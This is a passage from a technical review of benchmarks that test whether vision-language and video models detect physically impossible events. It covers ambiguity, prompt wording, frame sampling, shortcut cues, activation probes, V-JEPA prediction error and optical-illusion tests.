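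$$1 - \frac{u}{2} = 0.964, \quad \text{so } u \approx 7\%$$

The same calculation gives about 15% for the held-out set and 19% for videos in which an object changes shape or appearance while the camera moves, the videos on which people did worst. A model that understood all the clear videos and guessed on the rest would score as high as people did. This much ambiguity can't explain why the models of 2025 scored close to 50%.

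This estimate could be too low, because people had some help. Bordes and colleagues first showed them ten videos in which everything behaved normally, so they knew what to expect from the simulator. Each person also judged all four versions of a scene, while the models saw one video at a time. Someone who has seen the ball both bounce off the brick and pass through it can more easily tell which event is supposed to be impossible. Bordes and colleagues gave the models more detailed instructions to make up for this, but don't report how well people would do with a single video and no introduction.

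Still pictures leave more room for ambiguity. People chose the right object in 84.8% of Khangaonkar and colleagues' two-view pairs, so by the same reasoning about 17% of the pairs may be unclear, which is much too few to explain GPT-5's score of 34.2%.

Designers can reduce the problem by staging scenes more carefully. Bordes and colleagues replaced the plain screens of the original IntPhys partly because the screens looked so artificial that they lowered people's scores. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, keeps only everyday scenarios with a clear, visible outcome and includes that outcome in the prompt, for example by adding that a ball rolling across a table reaches the edge and falls off.

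### The wording of the question

Changing a prompt can change many of a model's answers without making the model better at telling possible scenes from impossible ones. *PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) tested InternVL2.5 26B on the same possible and impossible videos with three prompts. The first didn't mention where the videos came from, the second said they might be AI-generated, and the third said they were. With each successive prompt, the model judged more of the impossible videos to be impossible, but also more of the possible ones.

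Wang and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of physics but assume that a video is real, and therefore normal, unless they are told otherwise. A simpler explanation is that the prompts made the model readier to call any video implausible, but the model's explanations of what was wrong also became more precise, which favours the researchers' interpretation. However, all the possible videos in this benchmark were real footage, so the third prompt gave the model false information about half of the comparison. Scoring only the impossible videos would have made the prompt look like a pure improvement. In the clipping test, a more specific question had the opposite effect on GPT-5.5, reducing both its correct detections and its false alarms.

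Bordes and colleagues tried three prompts on IntPhys 2. One was short and asked for a yes or no at the end. The other two gave longer instructions and demanded only the answer, as "yes" or "no" in one and as 1 or 0 in the other. They found that the choice of prompt could have a "huge impact", and that the best prompt for one model might not be the best for another. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with "yes" and "no" than with digits, while Qwen2.5-VL couldn't follow the instruction to answer with a digit. Some models gave different answers to the same prompt and video even after the researchers had turned off the usual randomness in the models' output.

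A score from a single prompt is therefore unreliable. But the published scores already come from each model's best run, and the highest was only 55.6%. A very different prompt might do better, but the choice among these three can't explain a gap of about 40 points.

*Pixels to Principles* (2025) tests whether models fail because they don't understand what counts as implausible. Its detailed prompt specifies exactly what makes a video implausible, such as the ball remaining suspended in mid-air. This should reduce a question about physics to one about where the ball is. Yet in all nine models tested, the language model failed to make full use of the relevant information from the vision encoder. The main cause therefore can't be an unclear question, but it could be a weak connection between vision and language.

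Asking for comparisons instead of separate judgments doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In *PhysVista* (2026), models scored low both when rating how plausible a video was and when comparing the plausibility of different videos. If their only problem were a tendency to call videos plausible, comparisons should have been much easier, because the tendency would apply equally to every video and cancel out, as it does under Zhu and colleagues' rule.

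### The number and choice of frames

*InfiniteWorld* (2026), a benchmark of questions about physics in videos, includes questions about instants that usually fall between the frames the model receives. The prompts don't give the frames' timestamps, the frame rate or the length of the video, so the model has to estimate both what happened between the frames and how much time passed. A wrong answer might therefore reflect missing timing information as much as a poor grasp of physics. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored lower with the frames than without them.

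IntPhys 2 has a milder version of this problem. The Gemini models accept whole videos, but their software samples only one frame per second, which would leave about ten frames of a typical clip. Bordes and colleagues stretched the videos so that Gemini would receive more frames, and told the models to ignore the playback speed. A stretched video of a falling ball looks like slow motion, so a model that didn't follow this instruction might rate a normal fall as implausible. But most models did worse with more frames, so too few frames can't be the main reason for their low scores.

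The most thorough test of these effects is in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which stud​ies a different kind of physical commonsense called conservation. This is the principle that some changes in appearance leave a quantity the same. Pouring water into a taller glass, for example, doesn't change how much there is. Luo, Li and colleagues made 192 videos in which a number, length, size or volume stays the same, and 192 matching videos in which it changes. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would get a third right.

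They tested 112 models under 60 conditions, which combined four prompts, five frame counts from three to 16, and three ways of choosing the frames. They spaced the frames evenly, had 18 people pick the ones that best captured each event, or had a model pick them. None of these changes solved the problem. The models' average accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%, and most were only slightly above chance.

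Models that did better when a quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed, with a correlation of −0.51. Many seem to have answered "the same" by default. Luo and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model was correct on both videos in a matched pair. On this measure, 82 of the 112 models scored below 10%, while random answers would get about 11%.

Most models were also close to chance when each answer counted separately, so this strict rule isn't responsible for the low results, and the objection to Winoground's group score doesn't apply here. Missing frames can't explain the results either, because six people answered 98.35% correctly when Luo and colleagues gave them a sample of the same questions and frames.

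## The case that high scores come from the test

A test can also make a model look better than it is. A model may pass a test of impossible scenes without knowing how objects behave, by using the wording of the question, the position of the right answer, the look of computer-generated footage or the marks left by an editing program. Researchers have found such shortcuts in several benchmarks, and removing them usually lowers scores. Models still do better than guessing on most of the stricter tests, so shortcuts probably explain only part of their success.

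The AI company Reka released its video benchmark *PhysicalRealismBench-U* with a study of why models fail it. The researchers printed a number on each of a video's 120 frames and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to read the numbers back. It got all of them right when the numbers were consecutive but only 72% when they were random, although it could read every random number when given the frames as separate images. The model had evidently skipped frames in the video and filled in the missing numbers from the pattern. A test with only consecutive numbers would have suggested that it looked at every frame.

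### Answering without watching

*Impossible Videos* (Bai, Ci and Shou, 2025) introduced IPV-Bench, which contains 902 impossible videos from AI video generators. In one, a half-eaten cookie grows back. Others break biological, geographical or social rules. For example, one shows a talking fried egg and another shows snow in Singapore.

In the multiple-choice task, a model has to "select the impossible phenomenon" that best fits the video. For a video of a metal ball in water, the five options were that the ripples run backwards, the ball turns to liquid, the water level falls, the ball keeps growing, or the video is plausible. GPT-4o wrote the wrong options from one frame and a human description of what was impossible in the video. It was instructed to describe other impossible events and to match the right option in length and detail.

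In this format, the wording of the question reveals that something impossible happens, and the "plausible" option is never right because every video in the task is impossible. Ruling out that option raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%.

In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues gave two language models the questions about physical laws without the videos. GPT-4o got 51.2% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 46%. Ruling out one option can't explain scores that high, so the text must have contained other cues. Motamed and colleagues attribute the scores to both the wording and the position of the options, but don't measure the two effects separately. One possible cue is that the right option describes something that really happened in a video, while GPT-4o invented the others. GPT-4o might also have recognized the options it had invented, but Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well, so that can't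 be the main reason.

With the videos, GPT-4o had scored 76.7% on the same category of questions in Bai and colleagues' tests. If the two runs are comparable, the video helped it answer about half of the questions that it couldn't answer from the text:

$$\frac{76.7 - 51.2}{100 - 51.2} \approx 0.52$$

Some models did no better with the videos than GPT-4o did without them. Oryx scored 52.0% and Video-LLaVA 23.0%. A ranking based on these scores therefore partly reflects how well each model guesses from text.

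The ranking also changed when Bai and colleagues removed the options and asked what made each video impossible or unusual, though this wording still revealed that there was something to find. On physical laws, LLaVA-Next beat GPT-4o at multiple choice by 82.8% to 76.7%, but its descriptions scored 37.7 out of 100, against 58.2 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o marked these answers and may have favoured its own, though it also came first overall when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the marking. LLaVA-Next seems to have been much better at picking a violation from a list than at finding one without a list.

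Carefully written questions can also hint at what a video shows. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (2026) points out that a model can infer from a question about pouring that the video probably shows pouring. The model may then answer correctly without working out when the pouring happens or where the objects are.

### One question for two videos

Motamed and colleagues built ImplausiBench to make this kind of guessing harder. For each of 150 real videos, they had a video generator produce a different continuation from the first frame and a caption, repeating this until it contained a clear violation, such as an object that floats, vanishes or passes through something solid.

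Both videos in a pair share one question with seven options: three possible outcomes, three impossible ones and "none of the above". The right answer depends on which video the model sees. People wrote the options, and the researchers then tested language models on the questions without the videos. Whenever a model beat chance by using a text cue, the researchers rewrote the options.

In the final blind test, GPT-4o chose the right answer for 22.0% of the generated videos and 21.3% of the real ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 20.0% and 18.6%. Chance was 14.3%, so the rewriting had removed most but not all of the advantage. A model that can't see the videos has no basis for answering differently for the two halves of a pair. If GPT-4o gave the same answer both times, it was right for one of the two videos in 43.3% of the pairs (22.0 + 21.3). A single random guess used for both videos would be right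 for one of them in 28.6% of pairs. A model that always repeated its answer would score zero if it had to get both videos right, but Motamed and colleagues report the two halves separately.

In the main evaluation, the models didn't see the options. Motamed and colleagues asked them whether the events looked real or implausible, and why. People then judged whether each answer described the video correctly:

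| | Generated, impossible (%) | Real, possible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18.7 | 96.7 |
| InternVideo2.5 | 12.7 | 92.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.3 | 98.7 |

Scores on the real videos are high, but a model that called every video plausible could get 100% on that half of the test and 0% on the other. LLaVA-NeXT came very close to doing this. A model of the same name had scored 82.8% on the physical questions in IPV-Bench, where it was told that something was wrong and given a list of possible answers. The two studies may have used different versions, but the question format probably explains much of the difference.

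Training can reverse this bias. Ordinary training on possible and impossible videos raised LLaVA-NeXT's score on the generated half from 3.3% to 34.0%, but cut its score on the real half from 98.7% to 45.3%. The TRAVL training method produced higher scores than ordinary training on both halves, but the score on the real half was still only 47.3%.

### Guessing from the surroundings

A model can use a picture without relying on the part relevant to the question. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) examined this in seven open-weight models, mainly with POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object is in a photograph. Without any image, the models' accuracy fell from at least 94% to between 50% and 57%, close to chance, so they did depend on the picture. But with three quarters of the image blacked out, they still got between 76% and 81% right.

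Some of the objects may have remained visible in that test, so a second test is more revealing. Lan and colleagues took photographs that contained the object in question and used an image editor to replace it with something unrelated. The rest of the scene could still suggest the object, as a baseball player suggests a glove, but the right answer was now always "no". The six models in this test still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time.

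Lan and colleagues also withheld the image and added "unknown" as a possible answer. Six of the seven models never chose "unknown", even though they were guessing.

These benchmarks contain ordinary photographs, so the effect should be different on tests of impossible scenes. In a kitchen, a mug is usually resting on the table, so a model that relies on the surroundings will tend to call the scene possible. It will do well on possible scenes and badly on impossible ones, as most of the models did on ImplausiBench. A high score on ordinary scenes is therefore poor evidence that a model has checked whether anything is wrong.

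### Recognizing generated footage

Any test that compares generated videos with real ones, as Video-HOCA's plausibility task does, can reward a model just for recognizing generated footage. In one IPV-Bench task, Bai and colleagues measured this ability directly by mixing generated videos with similar real ones and asking, "Is the provided video generated by AI?"

Video-LLaVA distinguished real from generated videos with 72.7% accuracy, and its accuracy was nearly equal on the two kinds. But it scored only 23.0%, barely above chance, when asked to choose which physical law a video violated from five options. It could often recognize generated footage without identifying what was impossible in it. On a benchmark that pairs real videos with generated ones, such a model might score over 70% for judging plausibility just by detecting which videos were generated.

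Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench*, an earlier draft of the company's announcement, makes this objection to another benchmark, whose real and generated videos share only their first frame. It argues that the comparison doesn't separate whether a video is generated from whether it contains a glitch. ImplausiBench has the same kind of pairs, but a model also has to explain what is wrong, which it can't work out from the look of the footage.

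### Learning how the violations were made

Using one program for both possible and impossible pictures removes that cue, but the way each violation is created can still leave traces. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, measured how much a trained model depends on these traces. They rendered 500 families of simple indoor scenes, each with one normal picture and ten with violations, including a floating object, a missing shadow, a reflection at the wrong angle and a distant object that hides a nearer one.

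They trained models on 300 families and used 50 more to choose the best version of each. The remaining 150 families form three test sets. The first has new scenes made in the same way as the training scenes. The second has unfamiliar shapes, materials and lighting. The third looks like the training set, but its violations are made with a different method. For example, changing the lighting can make a shadow fall in the wrong direction, and so can pasting in a shadow from a second rendering. The training set uses only one of these methods.

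The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

They calculated F1 for each possible label and took the average. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B after training, along with the majority verdict of three people on a sample of pictures:

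| | Violation or not | Kind of violation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, same methods | 94.8 | 64.0 |
| LLaVA, unfamiliar appearance | 86.7 | 52.4 |
| LLaVA, unfamiliar methods | 77.9 | 40.8 |
| People, same methods | 96.0 | 82.0 |

On the first test set, the model was almost as good as people at deciding whether a picture contained a violation of physics. But its score for naming the violation fell by 23.2 points when the violations were made by a different method, twice as much as when only the appearance changed. Esfahani and colleagues conclude that the model learned something useful about the kinds of violation but also relied heavily on how they were made.

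Shortcuts may not explain the full 23.2-point drop, because the new violations may also have been harder for people to see. The researchers tried to match the size and strength of the violations across methods, but they report human scores only for the first test set.

Other shortcuts may survive even in the third test set. Erasing the shadow where an object touches the floor can leave a bright rim. The scenery could also reveal a violation, because reflection violations need a reflective wall and depth-order violations need a second object. Each family has only one normal picture in the scored set, so if that picture lacks the wall or the second object, the presence of the missing item in another picture could reveal a violation.

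An early trial also shows why a high score on one kind of violation can be misleading. LLaVA correctly labelled 99.3% of the floating objects but none of the pictures with an impossible depth order. In scenes made of boxes and balls, a gap beneath an object may be enough to identify it as floating. A model that had learned only this rule would wrongly label a mug hanging from a hook as floating.

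### An accuracy of 88% at chance level

Each family in the same benchmark has ten violations and one normal picture, so a program that always answers "violation" gets 500 of the 550 test pictures right, or 90.9%.

Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 88.4%, which sounds impressive until one separates the two kinds of picture. It flagged 97.0% of the violations but accepted only 2.0% of the normal pictures, which is one out of 50. Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds equal weight by averaging these figures:

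$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{97.0 + 2.0}{2} = 49.5\%$$

A model that always gives the same answer, or answers at random, scores 50% on this measure. The untrained model therefore showed no ability to tell violations from normal pictures, even though its ordinary accuracy was 88.4%. Training raised its balanced accuracy to 92.7% on the first test set, a much larger gain than the rise in ordinary accuracy to 98.4%.

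Balanced accuracy corrects for uneven numbers, but it can't detect shortcuts. A model that recognized every violation by a smudge would score 100%.

### Similar videos with opposite answers

A stricter remedy is to put the misleading cue in both halves of a pair. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) does this on a large scale with MVPBench, a set of 55,000 multiple-choice items from nine sources, including first-person footage, recordings of robots and tests based on infant research. Each video has a similar partner with the same question but the opposite answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

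A model that uses only the text scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. The best open-source model scored 40.2%, and people scored 92.9%.

The scoring rule accounts for some of this gap, as it does on Winoground. If a model gets both videos right in 40.2% of pairs and exactly one right in the rest, 70.1% of its individual answers are correct. But when scores are corrected for chance, so that guessing scores zero, the model still gets only about 20% and people get 91%.

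MVPBench's video pairs only remove cues that are the same in both videos. Meta FAIR explains that an automatic process matched existing videos to make the pairs, so two videos may differ in ways unrelated to the question. If one of those differences correlates with the right answer, a model can still exploit it. MVPBench also covers many ordinary events, so its overall score doesn't measure how well a model recognizes impossible ones.

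Single frames are another source of shortcuts. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) notes that MVBench, a widely used video benchmark, favours models that recognize what appears in one frame. *TimeBlind* (2026) addresses this by pairing videos with the same static content that differ only in how events unfold over time. Each of its 600 items has four combinations of video and question. The best of more than 20 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, told the two videos apart in 48.2% of the items, compared with 98.2% for people.

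### The same scene with and without a violation

Reka controls the pairs more tightly by rendering each scene twice in a physics simulator, once normally and once with a single violation. PhysicalRealismBench-U has 600 such pairs. In the altered version, an object may appear, vanish, change shape, defy gravity, start moving without a cause or pass through another object. Another 100 videos show an object passing behind something and coming out normally, to check whether models report violations that aren't there.

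For every video, a model answers a yes-or-no question about each of the six kinds of violation, giving 7,800 answers in total. Only 600 of them should be "yes". A model that always answered "no" would be right 92.3% of the time, so Reka uses F1, which would be zero for that model. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 14% for detection alone.

Reka's main score also requires the model to identify the object and the frames in which the violation occurs. The objects are numbered and each frame shows a counter, so a program can check the answer exactly. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 60.1%, when it received the frames as individual images. The lowest score was about 14%.

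Reka found that models used a shortcut when an object vanished near the edge of the picture. They often claimed that it had left the scene, even if it hadn't been moving or was too far from the edge to get there in time. In another test, the researchers gave the models each object's position in every frame as text. This raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 141% on videos in which an object starts moving without a cause. Reka concludes that the models understand physics better from text than from video. But the text also lets a model solve the task by finding a sudden change in a column of numbers, which requires less understanding of physics than Reka's conclusion implies.

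Having to name the object and the frames makes lucky guesses much less likely, but a model could still answer correctly by detecting rendering traces. If the simulator left a small flicker whenever it made an object vanish, the flicker would occur at the right place and time. The change in graininess in the original IntPhys was a flaw of this kind. Reka also writes that no human would make such mistakes, but it has published baselines only for models.

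### Success that shortcuts don't explain

Lower scores on better-controlled tests don't prove that the earlier successes came from shortcuts, because the new tests often also have stricter scoring and different videos. For example, a model that uses no shortcuts and judges 75% of individual videos correctly will get both videos right in only about 56% of pairs if its mistakes are independent. To find out how much a shortcut contributed, researchers would have to remove it and keep the scoring and difficulty the same. Esfahani and colleagues come closest to this by changing how they make the violations.

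Models also don't always use the shortcuts available to them. They could have rejected ImplausiBench's impossible videos because the videos looked AI-generated, but they accepted most of them.

Some of the successes are hard to explain by shortcuts. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly described the violation in 62 of ImplausiBench's 150 generated videos and reported none in the 150 real ones. It had no answer options to choose from, and recognizing that a video was generated wouldn't have told it which event was impossible. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 40.8 on violations made by unfamiliar methods, where random labels would score about 9. GPT-6 Astra scored 77.4% on IntPhys 2, whose videos come in sets of four designed so that a model judging by the setting or the motion alone would score only 50%.

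These results don't settle how general the models' knowledge is. A model could learn from watching objects that one that vanishes near the edge has left the scene, which is a sensible rule for most real footage. The rule fails when the object wasn't heading out of the picture or couldn't have reached the edge in time, and a model can detect those cases only by following the object's path.

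## The case that models detect violations but do not report them

A model might detect that a mug has sunk into a table and still call the scene possible. On this reading, the vision encoder captures the violation, but the language model fails to use that information, or a strong expectation about what usually happens overrides it. Low scores would then reflect a faulty connection between vision and language rather than a lack of knowledge about how objects behave.

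Several experiments support part of the claim that models detect violations but do not report them. Some vision encoders carry information that separates possible from impossible videos on a simple benchmark, and models sometimes answer from memory even when the picture contradicts them. It is much less clear that the information inside the models amounts to detecting a violation, or that errors on optical illusions explain errors on solidity and support.

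### Probing nine models

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, without changing the model, to find out what information those activations contain. If the probe can separate possible from impossible videos that it wasn't trained on, the activations must differ systematically between the two.

In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni probed nine open-weight models, three sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. They recorded activations at the last layer of the vision encoder and after the projection layer, the small network that converts visual features into the language model's format. They also recorded the language model's final layer, first after a short question about plausibility and then after a long prompt that explained what counted as a violation. They averaged each video's activations into a single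 vector, trained a small neural network on 80% of the videos, and tested it on 10%.

When the researchers asked the models whether the events in GRASP's Level 2 videos were plausible, no model got more than 54% right. Probes of the vision encoder's activations did far better, reaching 85.0% for the largest InternVL2.5, 80.2% for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision and 70.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. In all nine models, a probe of the language model after the long prompt did worse than a probe of the vision encoder. Probe accuracy had already dropped at the projection layer in most models, though it rose there in two sizes of InternVL2.5.

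Ballout and colleagues also plotted the activations of the largest LLaVA-OneVision model in two dimensions, so that similar videos lay close together. In the vision encoder, the videos formed 15 clusters that matched GRASP's 16 scenes, with two similar scenes merged into one. The clusters were less distinct in the language model. Possible and impossible videos did not form separate groups in any of the plots, and only the trained probes could separate them.

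The newer models also passed GRASP's simpler Level 1, which the models of 2023 had largely failed. Qwen2.5-VL 72B averaged 99.7% when the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. On the direction of a rolling ball, it scored 99.4% by this method but only 52.5% when it wrote its answer freely. The model clearly had information about direction that its written answers often failed to convey. On plausibility, however, the models still scored poorly when the researchers compared probabilities.

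### What a successful probe leaves open

Comparing 85% with 54% is unfair because the probes learned from more than 3,000 labelled videos and the models got none. The training and test videos also apparently came from the same 16 scenes, so a probe could have learned a separate rule for each scene. In a scene where an object should drop, for example, it could learn that a ball high up in the picture means "implausible". That rule requires the vision encoder to represent where the ball is, but not that the ball should have fallen.

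The results on IntPhys 2, whose scenes are much more varied, fit this suspicion. Every probe scored at chance, in the vision encoders as well as the language models. Ballout and colleagues therefore found no evidence that the encoders held information about violations that the language models could have lost.

Failed probes are not conclusive either. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns that a failure on averaged features doesn't prove the information is absent. Averaging over a whole video discards much of the information about where and when things happened. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, measured how much this matters in encoders trained on video. They counted an IntPhys 2 scene as correct only if both possible videos scored above both impossible ones, which random scores would achieve one time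 in six. For an encoder called VideoMAE, a linear probe of averaged activations got 31.4% of scenes right, while a probe that received the activations in sequence got 73.9%. For V-JEPA 2, the figures were 38.6% and 66.0%.

These encoders are not the ones inside Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL2.5, so the experiment mainly shows how much averaging can hide. A stronger probe can also do more of the detection itself. If it learns to compare a ball's position before and after a brick, the encoder may have supplied only the positions.

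Other studies place the loss at different points. *CueClash* (2026) tested depth perception in two sizes of Qwen3-VL. A probe could predict the depth of objects from the visual tokens that enter the language model, explaining 86% of the variation, but the maps that the models drew lost much of this information. The probe had the advantage of being given exact outlines of the objects. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the slant of surfaces in four models and attributes the failure to the step from vision to language. Neither study tests violations of physics, but Celemin and colleagues suspected that poor depth judgment lay behind false reports of clipping. If depth information reaches the language model, the problem may lie in how the model uses it.

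A probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe finds. It might detect the time of day from the shadows in a kitchen photograph, even if the model's answers about mugs never depend on it. To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

A linear probe for plausibility identifies a direction in the activations along which possible and impossible videos differ. Researchers could erase the activations' component along that direction while the model processes a video of a ball hanging in mid-air. If the probability of the answer "implausible" stayed the same, the model wasn't using that component to answer. They could also amplify the component. If the model then started to judge new videos correctly, the information was already present but had too little influence on the answer. As a control,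 they could make equally large changes in a random direction, which should neither change that probability nor improve the model's judgments.

Ballout and colleagues did not intervene in this way. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) used causal tracing, a related method that corrupts a model's visual information and then restores parts of it to find which parts affect the answer. The most influential visual tokens often lay outside the target region of the image. A probe that reads the patches showing a mug could therefore succeed by using information that has little effect on the model's answer about the mug.

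### Measuring surprise instead of asking

Prediction error measures surprise in models that predict video, and it doesn't require a written answer. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's V-JEPA, the best-known such model, on pairs of possible and impossible videos.

V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns video into vectors, and a predictor. During training, a program hides large blocks of ordinary videos, and the predictor learns to fill in the vectors for the hidden parts. Predicting vectors instead of pixels lets the model ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flutter of leaves. In the test, the model receives the first part of a clip and predicts the vectors for the next part. The surprise is the distance between this prediction and the vectors that the encoder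 computes from the actual frames:

$$S = \left\| p\big(f(x_{\text{seen}})\big) - \bar{f}(x_{\text{next}}) \right\|_1$$

Here *f* is the encoder, *p* is the predictor, and $\bar{f}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The test repeats this calculation along the clip and averages the results. The video with the higher average in each pair counts as the model's answer for which one is impossible.

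V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the original IntPhys, while Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to name the impossible video in words, scored close to chance. V-JEPA is also a different model with different training, so its success does not show that Gemini detects violations that it fails to report when asked.

V-JEPA's average was also much lower on the other two benchmarks, at 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. On GRASP's support videos, a smaller version scored 98.1%, compared with 58.4% for untrained networks, but on solidity it did not significantly beat the untrained networks on either benchmark. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or that the model receives too few frames per second to follow them.

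Bordes and colleagues found that high scores on the original IntPhys did not carry over to IntPhys 2:

| | Original IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |

The harder scenes in IntPhys 2 and the splices in the original benchmark's impossible videos could each explain part of the fall in scores. V-JEPA 2 did worse than its predecessor on the original benchmark but slightly better on IntPhys 2, which is another reason not to treat 98% as a measure of physical knowledge.

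### What raises prediction error

A video of an impossible event can be hard to predict just because its motion is unusual. An object that jumps from one place to another violates continuity, but it also moves in a way that ordinary footage almost never shows. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, tried to separate impossibility from unusual motion by flipping videos or playing them backwards. A left-right flip keeps a video physically possible. Turning it upside down or reversing time makes it impossible if gravity or momentum is involved, because balls fall upwards or speed up by themselves. All these changes preserve basic statistics of motion.

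On GRASP, V-JEPA's prediction error rose for upside-down and reversed videos but not for left-right flips, as expected of a model that had learned gravity. On the original IntPhys, it rose only for left-right flips. A model that had learned gravity in general should not behave so differently on two sets of simple animations. Even the GRASP result has another possible explanation. Few training videos are upside down, so such footage may be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to falling.

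An experiment by Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tests support and solidity more directly. They rendered a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or carried on falling. V-JEPA 2 saw the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the rest:

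| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether or not anything was there to stop it. Over the opening, this looks like knowledge of support, because a ball that stops there is hanging in the air. A benchmark that included only the opening would therefore have made the model look competent. Above the platform, the same tendency gives the wrong result, because the error is lower when the ball passes through a solid surface.

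Hristov and colleagues then chose an error threshold on separate scenes and flagged every video above it as impossible. Balanced accuracy was 80.7% over openings but only 27.1% over platforms, where the threshold wrongly flagged every ball that came to rest normally. These figures imply that it flagged only about 54% of the balls that fell through the platform. The experiment shows that V-JEPA 2's prediction error can't be read as a measure of its knowledge of solidity. It doesn't prove that the model has no such knowledge, because it uses only one kind of simple scene.

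Even when the impossible video has the higher error, the extra error may come from somewhere other than the violation. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) marked where and when each violation became visible and compared the error there with the error over the whole frame. For a V-JEPA model partway through training on videos from infants' head-mounted cameras, the two measures ranked the videos differently in 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the whole-frame error was correctly higher for the impossible video, but the error around the violation was higher for the possible one. By the end of training, the measures disagreed on about 11% of pairs. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) also reports that V-JEPA's error rises and falls almost identically in the possible and impossible versions of the videos it examined, so a little noise can change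 which average is higher.

V-JEPA 2 may hold some information about physics that its prediction error does not reflect. Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations and tested them on IntPhys 2 scenes kept out of the training set. The probes judged 57.9% of videos correctly, compared with 50.0% for probes that used only colours and simple frame differences. The advantage was smaller and uncertain when the team used only videos with unaltered colours. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) likewise finds that another version of V-JEPA 2 does better on a surprise test when its predictions start from the encoder's middle layers instead of its last ones. Information about physics can evidently become less usable inside a purely visual model, so a weak link to language is not the only possible cause of such a loss.

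### Answers driven by expectation

A model could also answer from expectation rather than from what it sees. Optical illusions are useful for testing this because the internet is full of famous ones with explanations. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. A model can answer correctly by recognizing the figure and recalling that the circles are equal. If someone redraws the figure so that one circle really is larger, the recalled answer is wrong.

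*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested eight models on ten well-known illusions that had been altered so that they were no longer illusions. For example, lines were plainly different in length, and an ordinary duck replaced the ambiguous duck-rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of these ordinary pictures as illusions, and all or nearly all of them when the prompt began "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some of the simple control pictures, which were included only to check that the models could answer basic questions. Ten illusions are too few for precise estimates, but the errors are hard to attribute to poor visual perception when the differences are so large.

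Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built a larger test called VI-Probe from 27 illusions. They altered each illusion by varying amounts so that the usual answer became wrong. They also made control versions without the surrounding shapes that cause the illusion. For each picture, a model had to answer two opposite questions correctly, such as whether two circles are the same and whether they are different. The table shows how often models got both right:

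| | Illusion, original (%) | Illusion, altered (%) | Control, original (%) | Control, altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 |

The controls matter because a model might simply fail to see small differences. GPT-5 missed nearly half of the altered controls, so limited vision explains some of its errors. To estimate how much the familiar figure adds, Sun and colleagues divide the drop on illusions by the drop on controls:

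$$R = \frac{91.72 - 4.45}{96.55 - 52.24} \approx 1.97$$

For GPT-5, the familiar figure nearly doubled the drop, which the researchers interpret as memory overriding vision. Claude Opus 4.1 had a ratio of about 1, which they describe as memory and vision competing. Qwen2.5-VL 3B had a ratio of 0.13 and did badly on altered pictures of both kinds, which suggests that it often couldn't see the difference. The same wrong answer can therefore have different causes in different models.

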